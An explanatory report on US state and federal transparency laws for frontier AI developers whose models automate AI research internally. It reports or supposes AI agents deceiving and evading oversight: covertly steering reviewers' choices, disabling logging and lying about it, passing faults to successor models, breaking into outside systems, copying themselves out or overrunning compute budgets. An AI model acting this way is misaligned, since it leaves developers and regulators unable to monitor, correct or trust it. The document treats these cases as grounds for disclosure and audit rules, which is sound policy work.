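# US transparency rules for AI systems that automate AI research: laws, proposals and evidence

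## Automated AI research and why it is hard to see from outside

Companies that build large AI models now use those models to help build the next ones. Research automation is the use of AI systems for AI research and development work that people would otherwise do, such as writing training code, preparing data, running experiments and checking results. Most of it happens inside a few companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, and it often involves models that nobody outside has seen. Lawmakers in the United States are deciding how much developers should have to disclose about it. California's law on the largest models has been in force since January 2026, and New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, as CalMatters reported in *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026), though not all of these have taken effect. Congress has not passed a similar law, and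 on 4 December 2026 the Associated Press reported in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* that Congress had no clear consensus on what a federal law should contain.

The automation of AI research began with tools that completed the line of code a programmer was typing. The programmer still chose the task and read every suggestion. Chat assistants then wrote whole functions from a description in English. Today's systems are agents, in which a language model receives a goal, breaks it into steps, runs programs, reads the output and tries again, for hours if necessary. A researcher can ask an agent whether a change to the training data helps, and the agent will write the code, launch a small training run and draft a conclusion.

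Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, has proposed a six-level scale for how far a given task has been automated, from no AI involvement (level 0) to full autonomy (level 5). *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, uses the scale to describe the present state of automation. At level 3, "AI collaborates", agents do large parts of the work under close direction, while people make the decisions and combine the parts. At level 4, "AI leads", an agent carries most of a task from a broad request to a finished result, and people supervise, correct and approve. By its own measure, Anthropic had 26% of its AI research work at the "leads" level in August 2026.

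### One development cycle

A company that wants to improve on its current model starts with data. The current model helps generate and filter the text for pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a new language model learns by predicting enormous amounts of text. Researchers then test design changes in small, cheap experiments, and AI agents write much of the code. If the results look good, a senior person approves the large training run, which ties up expensive computing power.

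In the next stage, post-training, the new model attempts tasks and receives a score for each attempt. This score (the reward signal) often comes from an older model, and it shapes what the new model will tend to do afterwards. AI systems also do much of the work in the testing that follows. They build the test cases and simulated environments, and they filter and summarise the findings for people to read. Throughout, other AI systems monitor the agents and flag behaviour that looks harmful.

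At some point in this sequence, the new model becomes good enough to be useful. Staff start using it to write code and run experiments for the next model while the company is still deciding whether to sell the new one. Internal use, or internal deployment, means a developer's use of a model inside the company, whether or not the company ever releases it. In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) distinguish internal deployment from development itself, in which a tool exists but does no operational work yet. This distinction is hard to apply when the operational work is itself AI development.

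Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then speed up the next round. Some people reserve the term for a more extreme case. The California announcement in *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (Random Lengths News, 2026) describes a model that can design its own successor without human input. Pistillo and colleagues quote OpenAI as saying that a weaker form can occur "even while people remain involved". If a disclosure duty applied only to the extreme case, it would begin only once people were no longer involved, when the information would be least useful to anyone hoping to prepare.

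### What a release-based rule misses

Manufacturers normally test cars and toys for safety before selling them. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do on their own, points out in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) that such testing suits products whose main risk is to the consumer. A model running inside its developer's network has no consumers yet, but it may already have access to the company's code and computers.

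A company can use a model internally long before releasing it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI did this with GPT-4 for about six months. A company may also decide to keep a model for itself, in which case a rule that applies only from release would never cover it. Kwon and Casper argue that automating scarce expertise gives a developer an advantage over its rivals that is too valuable to pass up, and that some uses will seem too strategically important, or too risky, to expose to outsiders.

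The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a September 2025 federal bill, would direct evaluators to look for scheming and loss of human control, dangers that would probably appear first in internal use. But Kwon and Casper read its enforcement provisions as applying only when a developer releases a system externally.

Even a rule that covers internal use is hard to apply because regulators lack information. Outsiders can learn about a public model from user complaints, researchers' tests and competitors' analysis. Internal use produces none of these, so a regulator has no way to discover that a system exists and cannot easily ask about it. Kwon and Casper call this circular, because oversight needs information that only oversight could compel. Outsiders also can't learn much about the internal version of a model from the public one. Staff often work with "helpful-only" versions, which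 comply with any request, and may let a model change experimental code or launch training runs. They can also keep adjusting the model week by week, with no release date to prompt a new assessment.

Pistillo and colleagues note that companies' published model reports do not fill the gap, because they cover individual models at public release and leave out how the company organises its research. In August 2026, the trade publication MeriTalk quoted Representative George Whitesides, a California Democrat, as saying that Washington was "essentially flying blind" on the pace of the change.

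### Speed, review and the sceptics

One reason to want disclosure is that capabilities may advance faster than safeguards and rules. If each generation of models shortens the work on the next, there is less time for testing and lawmaking. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* mentions economic models in which automated research produces in months what would take many years at the current rate. Safeguards could keep up if agents speed up safety research as much as capabilities research. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, treat whether this will happen as an open question, and they doubt that existing data, mostly scores on capability tests, can answer it.

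*AI Behind Closed Doors* argues that automating AI research could lead to runaway progress without anyone outside the company knowing. Stix and colleagues expect developers to use their most advanced systems internally first, and to have commercial reasons to keep them there. Once these systems do AI research, they help build better successors, which do the same research faster, and the code is produced more quickly than staff can review it. The paper raises two fears in particular. A misaligned system, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, could use its role in the research to escape human control, or a company could accumulate enormous power before any government noticed. Stix and colleagues therefore want governance to begin at internal deployment, and their proposals include targeted transparency, in which developers give specific information to the people who need it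 instead of publishing everything.

The early steps of that forecast have held up well, but runaway progress remains a conjecture. AI agents do a large share of the research work, and Pistillo and colleagues conclude that the 2026 incidents in which agents broke into outside systems arose from internal deployment. The two reports share several authors, so the later one is not an independent check on the earlier.

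Even without runaway progress, human review could fall short because agents can produce more than people can read. Using disclosures from OpenAI and Anthropic, Pistillo and colleagues estimate that people review less than 0.01% of agent activity at the two companies. This estimate counts only dedicated safety review, so it excludes engineers who look over an agent's code before using it. A low rate could also be safe if automated monitors caught nearly everything that mattered. That depends on how many serious problems get past both the monitors and the human reviewers, and Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of the reviewers.

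Review can also become a formality. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which participants chose the option that their AI agent had covertly favoured 86% of the time. They do not give the rate at which people choose the same option with a neutral agent, so the size of the effect is unclear. Still, the mechanism is plausible, because busy people tend to approve confident recommendations. If the agent making the recommendation is misaligned, and also supplies reward signals or summarises safety tests, it could pass its faults on to its successor, which Pistillo and colleagues call a "misalignment cycle".

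Sceptics doubt that the loop will gather much speed. Their argument has a simple mathematical core, known as Amdahl's law. If a fraction *p* of research time goes on work that AI makes *s* times faster, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

If coding takes half of researchers' time, making it ten times faster speeds up research as a whole by a factor of about 1.8. Even instantaneous coding would only double the speed, because the other half of the work would take as long as before. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, applies similar reasoning to Anthropic's reported gains from AI in a post that some of his colleagues disagree with. One contributor to the discussion describes testing more product ideas than before and finding good ones about as often.

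Computing power also limits AI research, because experiments need chips and faster coding does not supply more of them. Pistillo and colleagues quote the AI researcher Noam Brown, who thinks a company with the world's most brilliant people but "100x less compute" would probably make less progress than companies do today. Judgement may be another limit, since people still set the broad research directions and approve the costly runs.

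The same formula, though, gives companies a reason to keep automating. Automating half the work can at most double the speed of research, while automating nine-tenths can raise it up to tenfold, so the more a company automates, the more speed it gives up by keeping each remaining human step. Pistillo and colleagues expect competition to push companies to overcome these bottlenecks one by one. This seems more convincing for judgement than for computing power, because a company can hand a decision to an agent but cannot get more chips that way. The best outside measurement so far suggests a moderate effect. Pistillo and colleagues report that METR's assessment of November 2026 found Anthropic improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, with internal AI systems a likely contributor.

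A person could accept most of the sceptical case about speed and still worry about review, which depends on how much agents produce and how much authority they hold. Industry groups object to the cost. The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade association, complained that California's law would make developers prepare for "hypothetical risks rather than addressing actual, demonstrable harms", as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety* (2025). Chan and colleagues, by contrast, want companies to collect data because nobody yet knows how large the effects will be. They propose tracking how research spending divides between capital and labour, how researchers spend their time, and how often AI systems subvert the process.

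### Four forms of transparency

The most familiar form of disclosure is a public document, such as a developer's frontier AI framework (its written protocol for assessing and limiting catastrophic risk) or a report on a particular model. Researchers can look for mistakes, journalists can ask questions, and customers and investors can take their money elsewhere. Where a law requires publication, a state attorney general can seek penalties for a breach. But rivals can read these documents too, and developers often redact them. Publishing a metric also doesn't commit a company to any action. Anthropic and OpenAI have both released metrics on research automation, but *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) observes that neither has proposed a level at which those metrics would trigger limits.

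Confidential filings go to a government body that does not publish them, so they can include details that no company would make public, such as how much computing power agents may use without asking permission. Only the government can act on these filings, and how well it does so depends on its legal powers and whether it employs people who understand them. California's and New York's laws call for confidential summaries of risk from internal use. Kwon and Casper note that these summaries do not include the underlying evaluation data, so officials have to trust much of what companies report.

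The government learns from incident reports that something has already gone wrong. If officials hear within hours, they can warn other likely targets or help contain the damage, but after several weeks they can mostly just learn lessons. In California the reports go to the Office of Emergency Services, and the public will see anonymised yearly summaries from 2027. The definition of an incident matters as much as the deadline. CalMatters describes California's definition as a high bar, since it covers only events involving deaths, injuries or the "materialization of a catastrophic risk".

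Only outside audits let someone other than the developer examine the evidence. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on automated research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied in part on a survey of how its staff used the model, and METR objected to the sample size, the framing and the coarseness of the questions. A reader who had only the published conclusion would have had trouble raising these objections. An auditor cannot order a company to change anything, but the company's board can act on the findings, a regulator can do so if the law gives it access and authority, and the public can apply pressure if the auditor publishes.

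Auditors also depend on what developers let them see. In the most extensive independent assessment so far, according to Pistillo and colleagues, most of the decisive evidence was redacted, and a planned check on how much computing power went to safety was dropped midway. Money and access can also affect how candid auditors are. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies, as CalMatters reported in *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Apollo Research, which recommends independent examination, itself tests monitoring systems for Anthropic and OpenAI.

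States differ on whether to require audits. Illinois makes outside evaluation mandatory, while California and New York leave it optional, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, from CSIS, a Washington think tank. The White House has set a deadline of 31 December 2026 for frontier developers to hire external safety auditors, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet*. However, the September accord between President Trump and the companies, which covers such audits, is voluntary.

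## California's SB 53 and the laws of New York and Illinois

In the United States, the binding disclosure duties for frontier developers come from state law, and California passed the first such law. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025) describes it as probably the broadest public transparency law for AI developers in the country. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, Newsom called it a blueprint for other states. New York and Illinois have since copied most of it, often word for word.

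None of these laws mentions research automation. They apply to it only where a company's use of its own models could contribute to a catastrophe, so their coverage depends heavily on their definitions.

### Which models and risks SB 53 covers

Under SB 53, a frontier model is a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Anyone who has trained or started to train such a model is a frontier developer. Most of the duties fall on large frontier developers, meaning those that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

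These definitions cover models whether or not a company releases them. But the total excludes computing power used to run a model after training, so a company could go from a hundred research agents to a hundred thousand without crossing any threshold in the law. The law does not cover a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, however much research the model does.

Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.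 A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

A catastrophic risk can come from a company's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model, so the definition covers a research agent used inside the company. The agent poses such a risk if it might escape its developer's control and do a billion dollars' worth of damage. Faster research or a decline in human review counts only if the company can foresee it causing a disaster of the listed kinds. The "misalignment cycle" that worries Pistillo and colleagues, in which a faulty model passes its faults on to its successor, fits the definition badly because the faults would build up over several generations of models, while the law requires a single incident. A company could accept that such a cycle might end in one disaster and still maintain that it cannot foresee which one.

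### What companies must publish

A large frontier developer must publish and comply with a frontier AI framework that describes its approach to ten subjects. Seven concern catastrophic risk in general: outside standards, the capability thresholds at which a model could become dangerous, the safeguards based on those thresholds, third-party assessment, updates to the framework, incident response and internal governance.

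The other three are directly relevant to research automation. The company must explain how it reviews its risk assessments when it decides to use a model "extensively internally", and how it protects the weights (learned numbers) of unreleased models from theft and tampering. It must also explain how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, "including risks resulting from a frontier model circumventing oversight mechanisms".

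That last phrase is the part of SB 53 that most directly addresses the particular dangers of automated research. An agent that writes code, scores other models and filters test results has many chances to get around its monitors, and the company must publish how it handles this risk. The law lets the company decide what to commit to. A company could promise in its framework to keep agents away from the code that monitors them, or to discuss the matter annually, and either promise would address the subject. Companies may also redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but they must describe what they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

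SB 53 makes a company's safety framework enforceable by requiring the company to comply with it. A company that breaks a promise in its framework now risks a civil penalty, where before it risked embarrassment. The penalty also gives companies a reason to keep their promises vague.

SB 53 also requires developers to publish a report on each new frontier model, but only when they deploy it, which means making it available to a third party. Internal use alone therefore never triggers a public report. Giving an unreleased model to an outside firm mainly for testing does not count as deployment either. A large developer's report must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

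SB 53 does not require developers to measure research automation, or to tell anyone what share of their experiments agents run, how long agents work unsupervised or how much of their output people read. If agents did a tenth of the research at one company and nine-tenths at another, and both companies concluded that internal use carries little catastrophic risk, their filings could look much the same. The law prohibits materially false or misleading statements, but only about catastrophic risk, its management, and compliance with the framework. A company that overstated or understated the share of its research that agents lead would probably not break that rule unless the figure supported a claim about catastrophic risk.

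### What the state receives

A large frontier developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months. The developer can choose another "reasonable schedule" by informing the office in writing, and the law gives the office no veto. Because the duty covers "any assessment", the number to summarise depends largely on how often the company's own framework calls for one. Kwon and Casper call the summaries quarterly, which is correct as a default but makes the requirement sound firmer than it is.

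Only staff with a specific need to know may see these internal-use summaries, which are exempt from the state's public records law. SB 53 expressly allows the office and the attorney general to send incident reports and whistleblower reports to the Legislature, the governor or the federal government, but it has no such provision for the summaries. Officials may well have the power to share the summaries anyway, but that power is less certain than for the other reports, even though the summaries are the filings most relevant to research automation.

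Four kinds of event count as critical safety incidents. Three involve actual harm: interference with a model's weights that results in death or injury, a loss of control that causes death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. The fourth is a model using deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

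Deception is therefore the only reason a company would have to report a problem in automated research before anyone suffers harm. For example, an agent might switch off the logging on its own training runs and then tell its supervisors that the logs are complete. The company has to report this if it concludes that the event materially increases catastrophic risk, but not if it concludes that the agent was taking a shortcut to finish sooner. The company makes that judgement first, and officials cannot question it if they never hear of the event. An agent that breaks a rule openly does not meet the definition unless harm follows, which matters a great deal for the break-ins that agents carried out in 2026.

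A developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must inform the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. The state's reporting form must include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description and whether internal use was involved. After several years of reports, officials could use the last item to see what proportion of serious incidents begin inside companies.

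### Employees and penalties

Kwon and Casper consider whistleblowers essential, since insiders may be the only reliable source of information about violations involving internal systems. SB 53 bars a frontier developer from silencing or punishing a "covered employee" who warns the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who files a report and share the reports with directors every quarter.

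If a case goes to court and the employee shows that her disclosure contributed to the retaliation, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the disclosure.

SB 53's whistleblower protection is weakened by its definition of "covered employee", which includes only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A researcher who watches AI agents work all day may not have that responsibility. California's general whistleblower law would still protect her if she reported a violation, but SB 53's new protection for reporting a catastrophic danger that breaks no rule would not apply to her.

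The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for even the smallest company that qualifies as a large developer. Only the attorney general can sue for it. The penalty clause covers only large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that hides an incident breaks the law but faces no fine under that clause.

### How well the law fits internal use

Kwon and Casper credit SB 53 and the New York law with addressing internal use more explicitly than the other rules they examined. Their main criticism of the laws' scope is that neither law defines "extensively". This leaves unclear where extensive use begins between a dozen engineers trying a model for an afternoon and thousands of agents running on it for a month. The threshold could depend on duration, volume or how far the company relies on the output.

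This gap appears narrower in the statute than they make it sound. "Extensively" appears only in the item about reviewing assessments before a decision. The item on managing risk from internal use has no such limit, and neither does the duty to send summaries to the state. A company could not avoid those two duties by arguing that its use was modest. But it could delay the review that is meant to come before extensive use, and a review of a research agent is most valuable before that use begins.

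Kwon and Casper's second complaint concerns internal systems that change from week to week. In their example, a company assesses a system in January and then changes it in many small steps. By March the system may be far more capable, but if the company's own criteria treat each step as minor, no step triggers a disclosure. The problem is worse than this example suggests, because those criteria determine when a modified model needs a new public report, and SB 53 requires that report only when the company deploys the model. If the model is purely internal, even a change that the company considered enormous would not trigger a report. The first official record of the change would be the company's next summary to the state, and only if the company had made a new assessment.

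Kwon and Casper suggest two better ways to define which systems a law covers. Lawmakers could base duties on what a system does, such as whether the company depends on its work, whether it has access to sensitive infrastructure or whether it operates with reduced safeguards. This would cover research agents precisely, but regulators would have to trust companies to describe the work honestly. Lawmakers could instead apply duties above a threshold for the total computing power used to run a model. That is easier to verify and harder to evade, but it might cover a harmless system that does routine work at great scale and miss a dangerous one that uses little computing power. Kwon and Casper also warn that a broad rule could burden legitimate research, since using an agent to develop the next model is both an experiment and ordinary business.

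Kwon and Casper also list options for getting better evidence, without advocating any of them. For example, confidential filings could include the underlying data and methods, or companies could have to keep logs that others can audit. They point to nuclear plants, where federal inspectors work on site with live monitoring data. The comparison shows that confidentiality need not rule out inspection, but not that a state emergency office could do the same for AI, which would take staff able to understand what they were inspecting.

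### The first year in California

The California Legislature found that the major developers had already adopted frontier AI frameworks voluntarily, but that not all were reporting consistently or in enough detail. In December 2025, Anthropic published a framework written for SB 53. The law, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to have such a framework and allows penalties for departing from it.

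An early dispute showed how much can depend on a framework's wording. In early 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had breached its own framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had treated the model as having high cybersecurity capability, and the Midas Project argued that the framework therefore required safeguards against misalignment that OpenAI had not put in place. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous, and that the safeguards were necessary only if a model with high cybersecurity capability could also act autonomously over long periods, which it did not believe GPT-5.3-Codex could do.

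Whether or not OpenAI's reading is right, the company wrote the disputed sentence and can rewrite it, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The Midas Project cannot take the matter to court itself, because only the attorney general can seek a penalty. If the attorney general did sue, the false-statement rule would exempt OpenAI if its statements about its compliance were reasonable and made in good faith, and an ambiguous framework makes that defence easier. Still, the Midas Project could compare OpenAI's conduct with its framework only because the framework was published.

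Confidential reporting in the first year is much harder to judge. The yearly incident summaries and the attorney general's yearly reports on whistleblower disclosures do not start until 2027, and SB 53 does not require either to cover the internal-use summaries. The public may never learn how many companies sent internal-use summaries, how often they sent them, or whether officials asked any questions about them.

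### New York's changes

The New York State Legislature passed the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* in June 2025, before SB 53 became law, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes. She signed the amendment containing those changes on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, a delay that gives developers more time to prepare, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes.

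According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the amendment replaced much of the text with California's. A National Law Review account of the law lists incidents that match the earlier version, including the escape of model weights, unauthorised use of a model and a critical failure of technical or administrative controls. A failure of controls is far more likely in automated research than a death, but the final law covers it only if it also meets California's narrower definition. The final law also drops the earlier version's protection of employees from retaliation.

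The RAISE Act improves on SB 53's treatment of internal use in several places. A framework must describe "in detail" how the company "handles" each subject, while California requires only a description of how the company "approaches" it. A developer needs the agreement of a new office in the Department of Financial Services to send internal-use summaries less often than every three months. The act also expressly allows that office to share the summaries with other government bodies and directs it to consider sending them to the attorney general.

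Companies must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The period starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or when it learns enough to have a reasonable belief that one has. The second test is meant to stop a company from investigating for weeks before officially deciding that an incident occurred. But the law joins the two tests with "or", so a company might argue that the later date applies.

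Large developers must also register with the office before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, and renew their registration every two years. California has no such register. Kwon and Casper think registration partly solves the problem that a regulator cannot question a company it does not know about, though a register of companies does not show which systems they run internally.

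The most important difference may be the office's power to make rules. It can consider additional reporting or publication requirements if they would help safety and transparency and fit the act's purpose. In principle, New York could use this power to request figures on research automation without a new law. A developer could object that the act is about catastrophic risk, not the share of code written by agents. The office would then have to explain how the figure helps it judge that risk. This seems possible, since an assessment of internal use is hard to interpret without knowing how much internal use there is.

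### Illinois and the annual audit

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 6 July 2026, making Illinois the third state with such a law and the first to require annual independent audits (Levi, Ridgway et al., *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its framework and audit duties start in January 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). It sets no later date for incident reports or summaries of risk from internal use, so these appear to start in 2027. Illinois officials may therefore receive the summaries for a year before state law requires a framework to compare them with.

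The Illinois act's rules on internal use are close to New York's. The state's emergency management agency must approve any departure from the three-month schedule. The 72-hour deadline runs only from the moment the developer has facts to support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, which removes the alternative starting point. Illinois also protects more employees. It copied California's clause on covered employees and then amended its general Whistleblower Act to protect any employee who discloses a violation of the new act in good faith.

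The act's main addition is an annual audit, for which a large developer must hire a third party with expertise in frontier model safety. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the section of the act that covers the framework, the public model reports and the internal-use summaries. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and payment cannot depend on the result. The auditor gets access to all reasonably necessary materials, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer may require the auditor to work on the developer's premises and may restrict note-taking and copying.

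For research automation, an outside auditor could therefore check whether the company does what its framework promises about agents that evade oversight. If the framework requires a review before extensive internal use, the auditor can ask to see that review. A state official working from a summary can check much less. The auditor then writes a report that describes material departures from the requirements and assesses the company's internal controls. The company has 30 days to publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report.

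The Illinois act requires an audit of whether a company complies with its own framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass by following it. The auditor may recommend improvements to the company's procedures, but the act does not require the auditor to judge whether the company's risk thresholds are sensible or its agents are safe. The state, too, receives the redacted version of the auditor's report, so the company's redactions can leave officials knowing less than the auditor does.

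| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit from January 2028 |
| Internal-use summaries | Every three months, or on a schedule the developer sets | Every three months, or on a schedule the office accepts | Every three months, or on a schedule the agency accepts |
| Incident deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
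| Registration | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Mandatory outside audit | No | No | Yes, annual |
| Own whistleblower clause | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

Lawyers disagree about how to describe the three states' laws. Levi and colleagues call them an emerging patchwork, while Davis Wright Tremaine considers them substantially harmonised and a national standard in practice, because developers will operate their models in all three states. The texts fit the second description better, since their definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident are almost identical and a company could prepare one framework for all three states. The laws differ mostly in where a company sends its filings, how fast, and who checks them.

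The argument for a national standard is weaker for internal models, however. The RAISE Act applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. A company that sells a chatbot nationwide cannot avoid the act, but a company that keeps a research model on servers outside New York, for staff in the same state as the servers, might. If it developed and used the model entirely in California, the only law that clearly applied to the model would be SB 53, which has the longest deadline of the three state laws and does not require an audit.

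California has begun to set rules for outside assessment of AI systems, though hiring an outside assessor remains optional under SB 53. Governor Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026, and GovBuddy's bill tracker page, *SB 813* (2026), lists it as Chapter 179 of that year's statutes. CIO Dive reports that the law sets out how independent verification organisations (IVOs) can assess AI systems for compliance with state law. A companion measure, AB 1405, creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for their independence and integrity. Sen. Jerry McNerney, the author of SB 813, presented it as the first framework of its kind in the nation in his office's announcement, *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*.

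## The FRONTIER Act and its revision

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), or H.R. 9925, would do nationally much of what the three states do. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026. Many of its definitions and duties match SB 53's. It would add licensed outside assessors for the largest companies and bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers in the same areas. None of its nine sections mentions automated research or self-improvement. In November Trahan was rewriting the bill, and her new version would reportedly add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement.

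### From the June draft to the July bill

The bill began as part of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which Obernolte and Trahan released as a discussion draft on 4 June 2026. The draft ran to 269 pages, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). Besides rules for frontier models, it covered workforce development, AI literacy, cybersecurity and international standards, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes.

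The draft was a bargain over preemption, in which federal law displaces state law. According to a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI, Obernolte had tried for months to find a Democrat who would support a bill overriding state AI laws. Trahan wrote that the announcement of Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong cyber capabilities, had motivated her to join him. Other Democrats disliked the terms, and the co-chairs of the House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy, including Representative Ted Lieu, said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue", according to Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*.

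Seven weeks later, the sponsors introduced a stand-alone bill drawn from the draft, according to *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). The bill kept the independent verification organisation (IVO), a licensed private body that assesses a developer's safety practices. The *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*, from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, already includes the term among the definitions.

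The bill omits the draft's whistleblower protections. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report a violation. An employee could still report a critical safety incident through a confidential channel open to the public, but officials would not have to review her report, and the bill would not stop her employer from firing her for it. SB 53's protection against retaliation would probably remain in force, because the federal bill displaces state rules on what developers disclose but not on what their employees may disclose.

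### Which companies the bill covers

The FRONTIER Act uses the same computing threshold as SB 53 to define a frontier developer. It puts heavier duties on two tiers of larger companies, which must also meet all the duties of smaller ones.

| | Frontier developer | Large frontier developer | Very large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue over 36 months | Any | Above $50 million | Above $5 billion |
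| AI development spending over 36 months | Any | At least $1 billion | At least $10 billion |
| Duties added | Public report on each deployed model; incident reports | Published framework; annual compliance audit; registration; quarterly summaries on internal use | Continuing assessment by an IVO |

A company must meet both the revenue test and the spending test to enter a tier. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at $500 million of revenue in a single year, so the federal bill would cover some start-ups that spend heavily but earn too little to fall under SB 53. However, a laboratory that spent $5 billion and sold nothing would only have to report incidents to the government. It would not have to publish a framework or file summaries, even if it kept every model for its own research.

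A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would run most of the scheme and could raise the thresholds by regulation, but not lower them. The bill directs the Under Secretary to consider advances in algorithmic efficiency, which let developers reach the same capability with less computing power. Those advances are a reason to lower the threshold, and automated research may well speed them up.

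### What developers would publish and file

A large developer would have to publish a frontier AI framework within a year of enactment, and then comply with it. The framework would have to cover nine subjects, including how the company reviews its risk assessments when it decides whether to use a model internally. SB 53 applies this duty to "extensive" internal use, a term Kwon and Casper found too vague. The federal bill drops the word.

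The bill also drops SB 53's separate item on managing risk from internal use, including the risk of a model getting around its overseers. The Under Secretary could restore it, because the bill requires regulations on the minimum contents of frameworks, and those regulations must address at least the nine subjects.

An outside auditor would check each year whether the company had complied with its framework. The audit closely resembles the one in Illinois, and a company with an undemanding framework could pass either one easily. The bill is unclear about how much of the auditor's report the government would see. One clause gives federal officials access to a redacted version, but another requires developers to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy of anything they publish with redactions.

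The redaction rules are close to SB 53's, but they also let developers redact details of their "risk-prevention mechanisms", which could include how they monitor research agents.

The bill requires a public report on a model only when the developer supplies the model to a third party, so, as under SB 53, a model used only inside the company never needs one. Upgrades to such a model are exempt too, because the bill defines a "substantial modification" as a change in how the model is deployed.

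Companies would send the government a confidential summary of catastrophic risk from the use of their internal models every three months, unless the Under Secretary agreed to another schedule. State attorneys general could also opt in to receive the summaries. The federal wording seems to assume that a company has a current assessment each time, while SB 53 covers only assessments that the company has made.

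The bill defines catastrophic risk almost as California does, with the same casualty and damage thresholds for a single incident. Doubling the speed of research would therefore not, by itself, make an internal model a reportable risk.

### Incidents and penalties

The bill differs most from SB 53 in its rules on incidents. California requires a report on loss of control, or on interference with model weights, only if someone dies or is injured. Under the federal bill, both count as critical safety incidents even if nobody is harmed. The bill defines the other two kinds of incident, harm from a catastrophic risk and deception of the developer, much as California does.

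This would bring many more failures inside companies to the government's attention, though how many depends on the meaning of "loss of control", which the bill does not define. An incident in which an agent copied itself to an outside server would surely qualify. It is less clear whether one in which an agent exceeded its computing budget, and stopped when somebody noticed, would qualify. The Under Secretary has no express instruction to settle the question.

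Every frontier developer, including those below the size thresholds, would have 72 hours to report an incident, starting from the same point as in Illinois. The bill keeps California's 24-hour deadline for incidents that put life at imminent risk, and its requirement that reports state whether internal use was involved. From 2028 the Under Secretary would give Congress and the president anonymised yearly totals.

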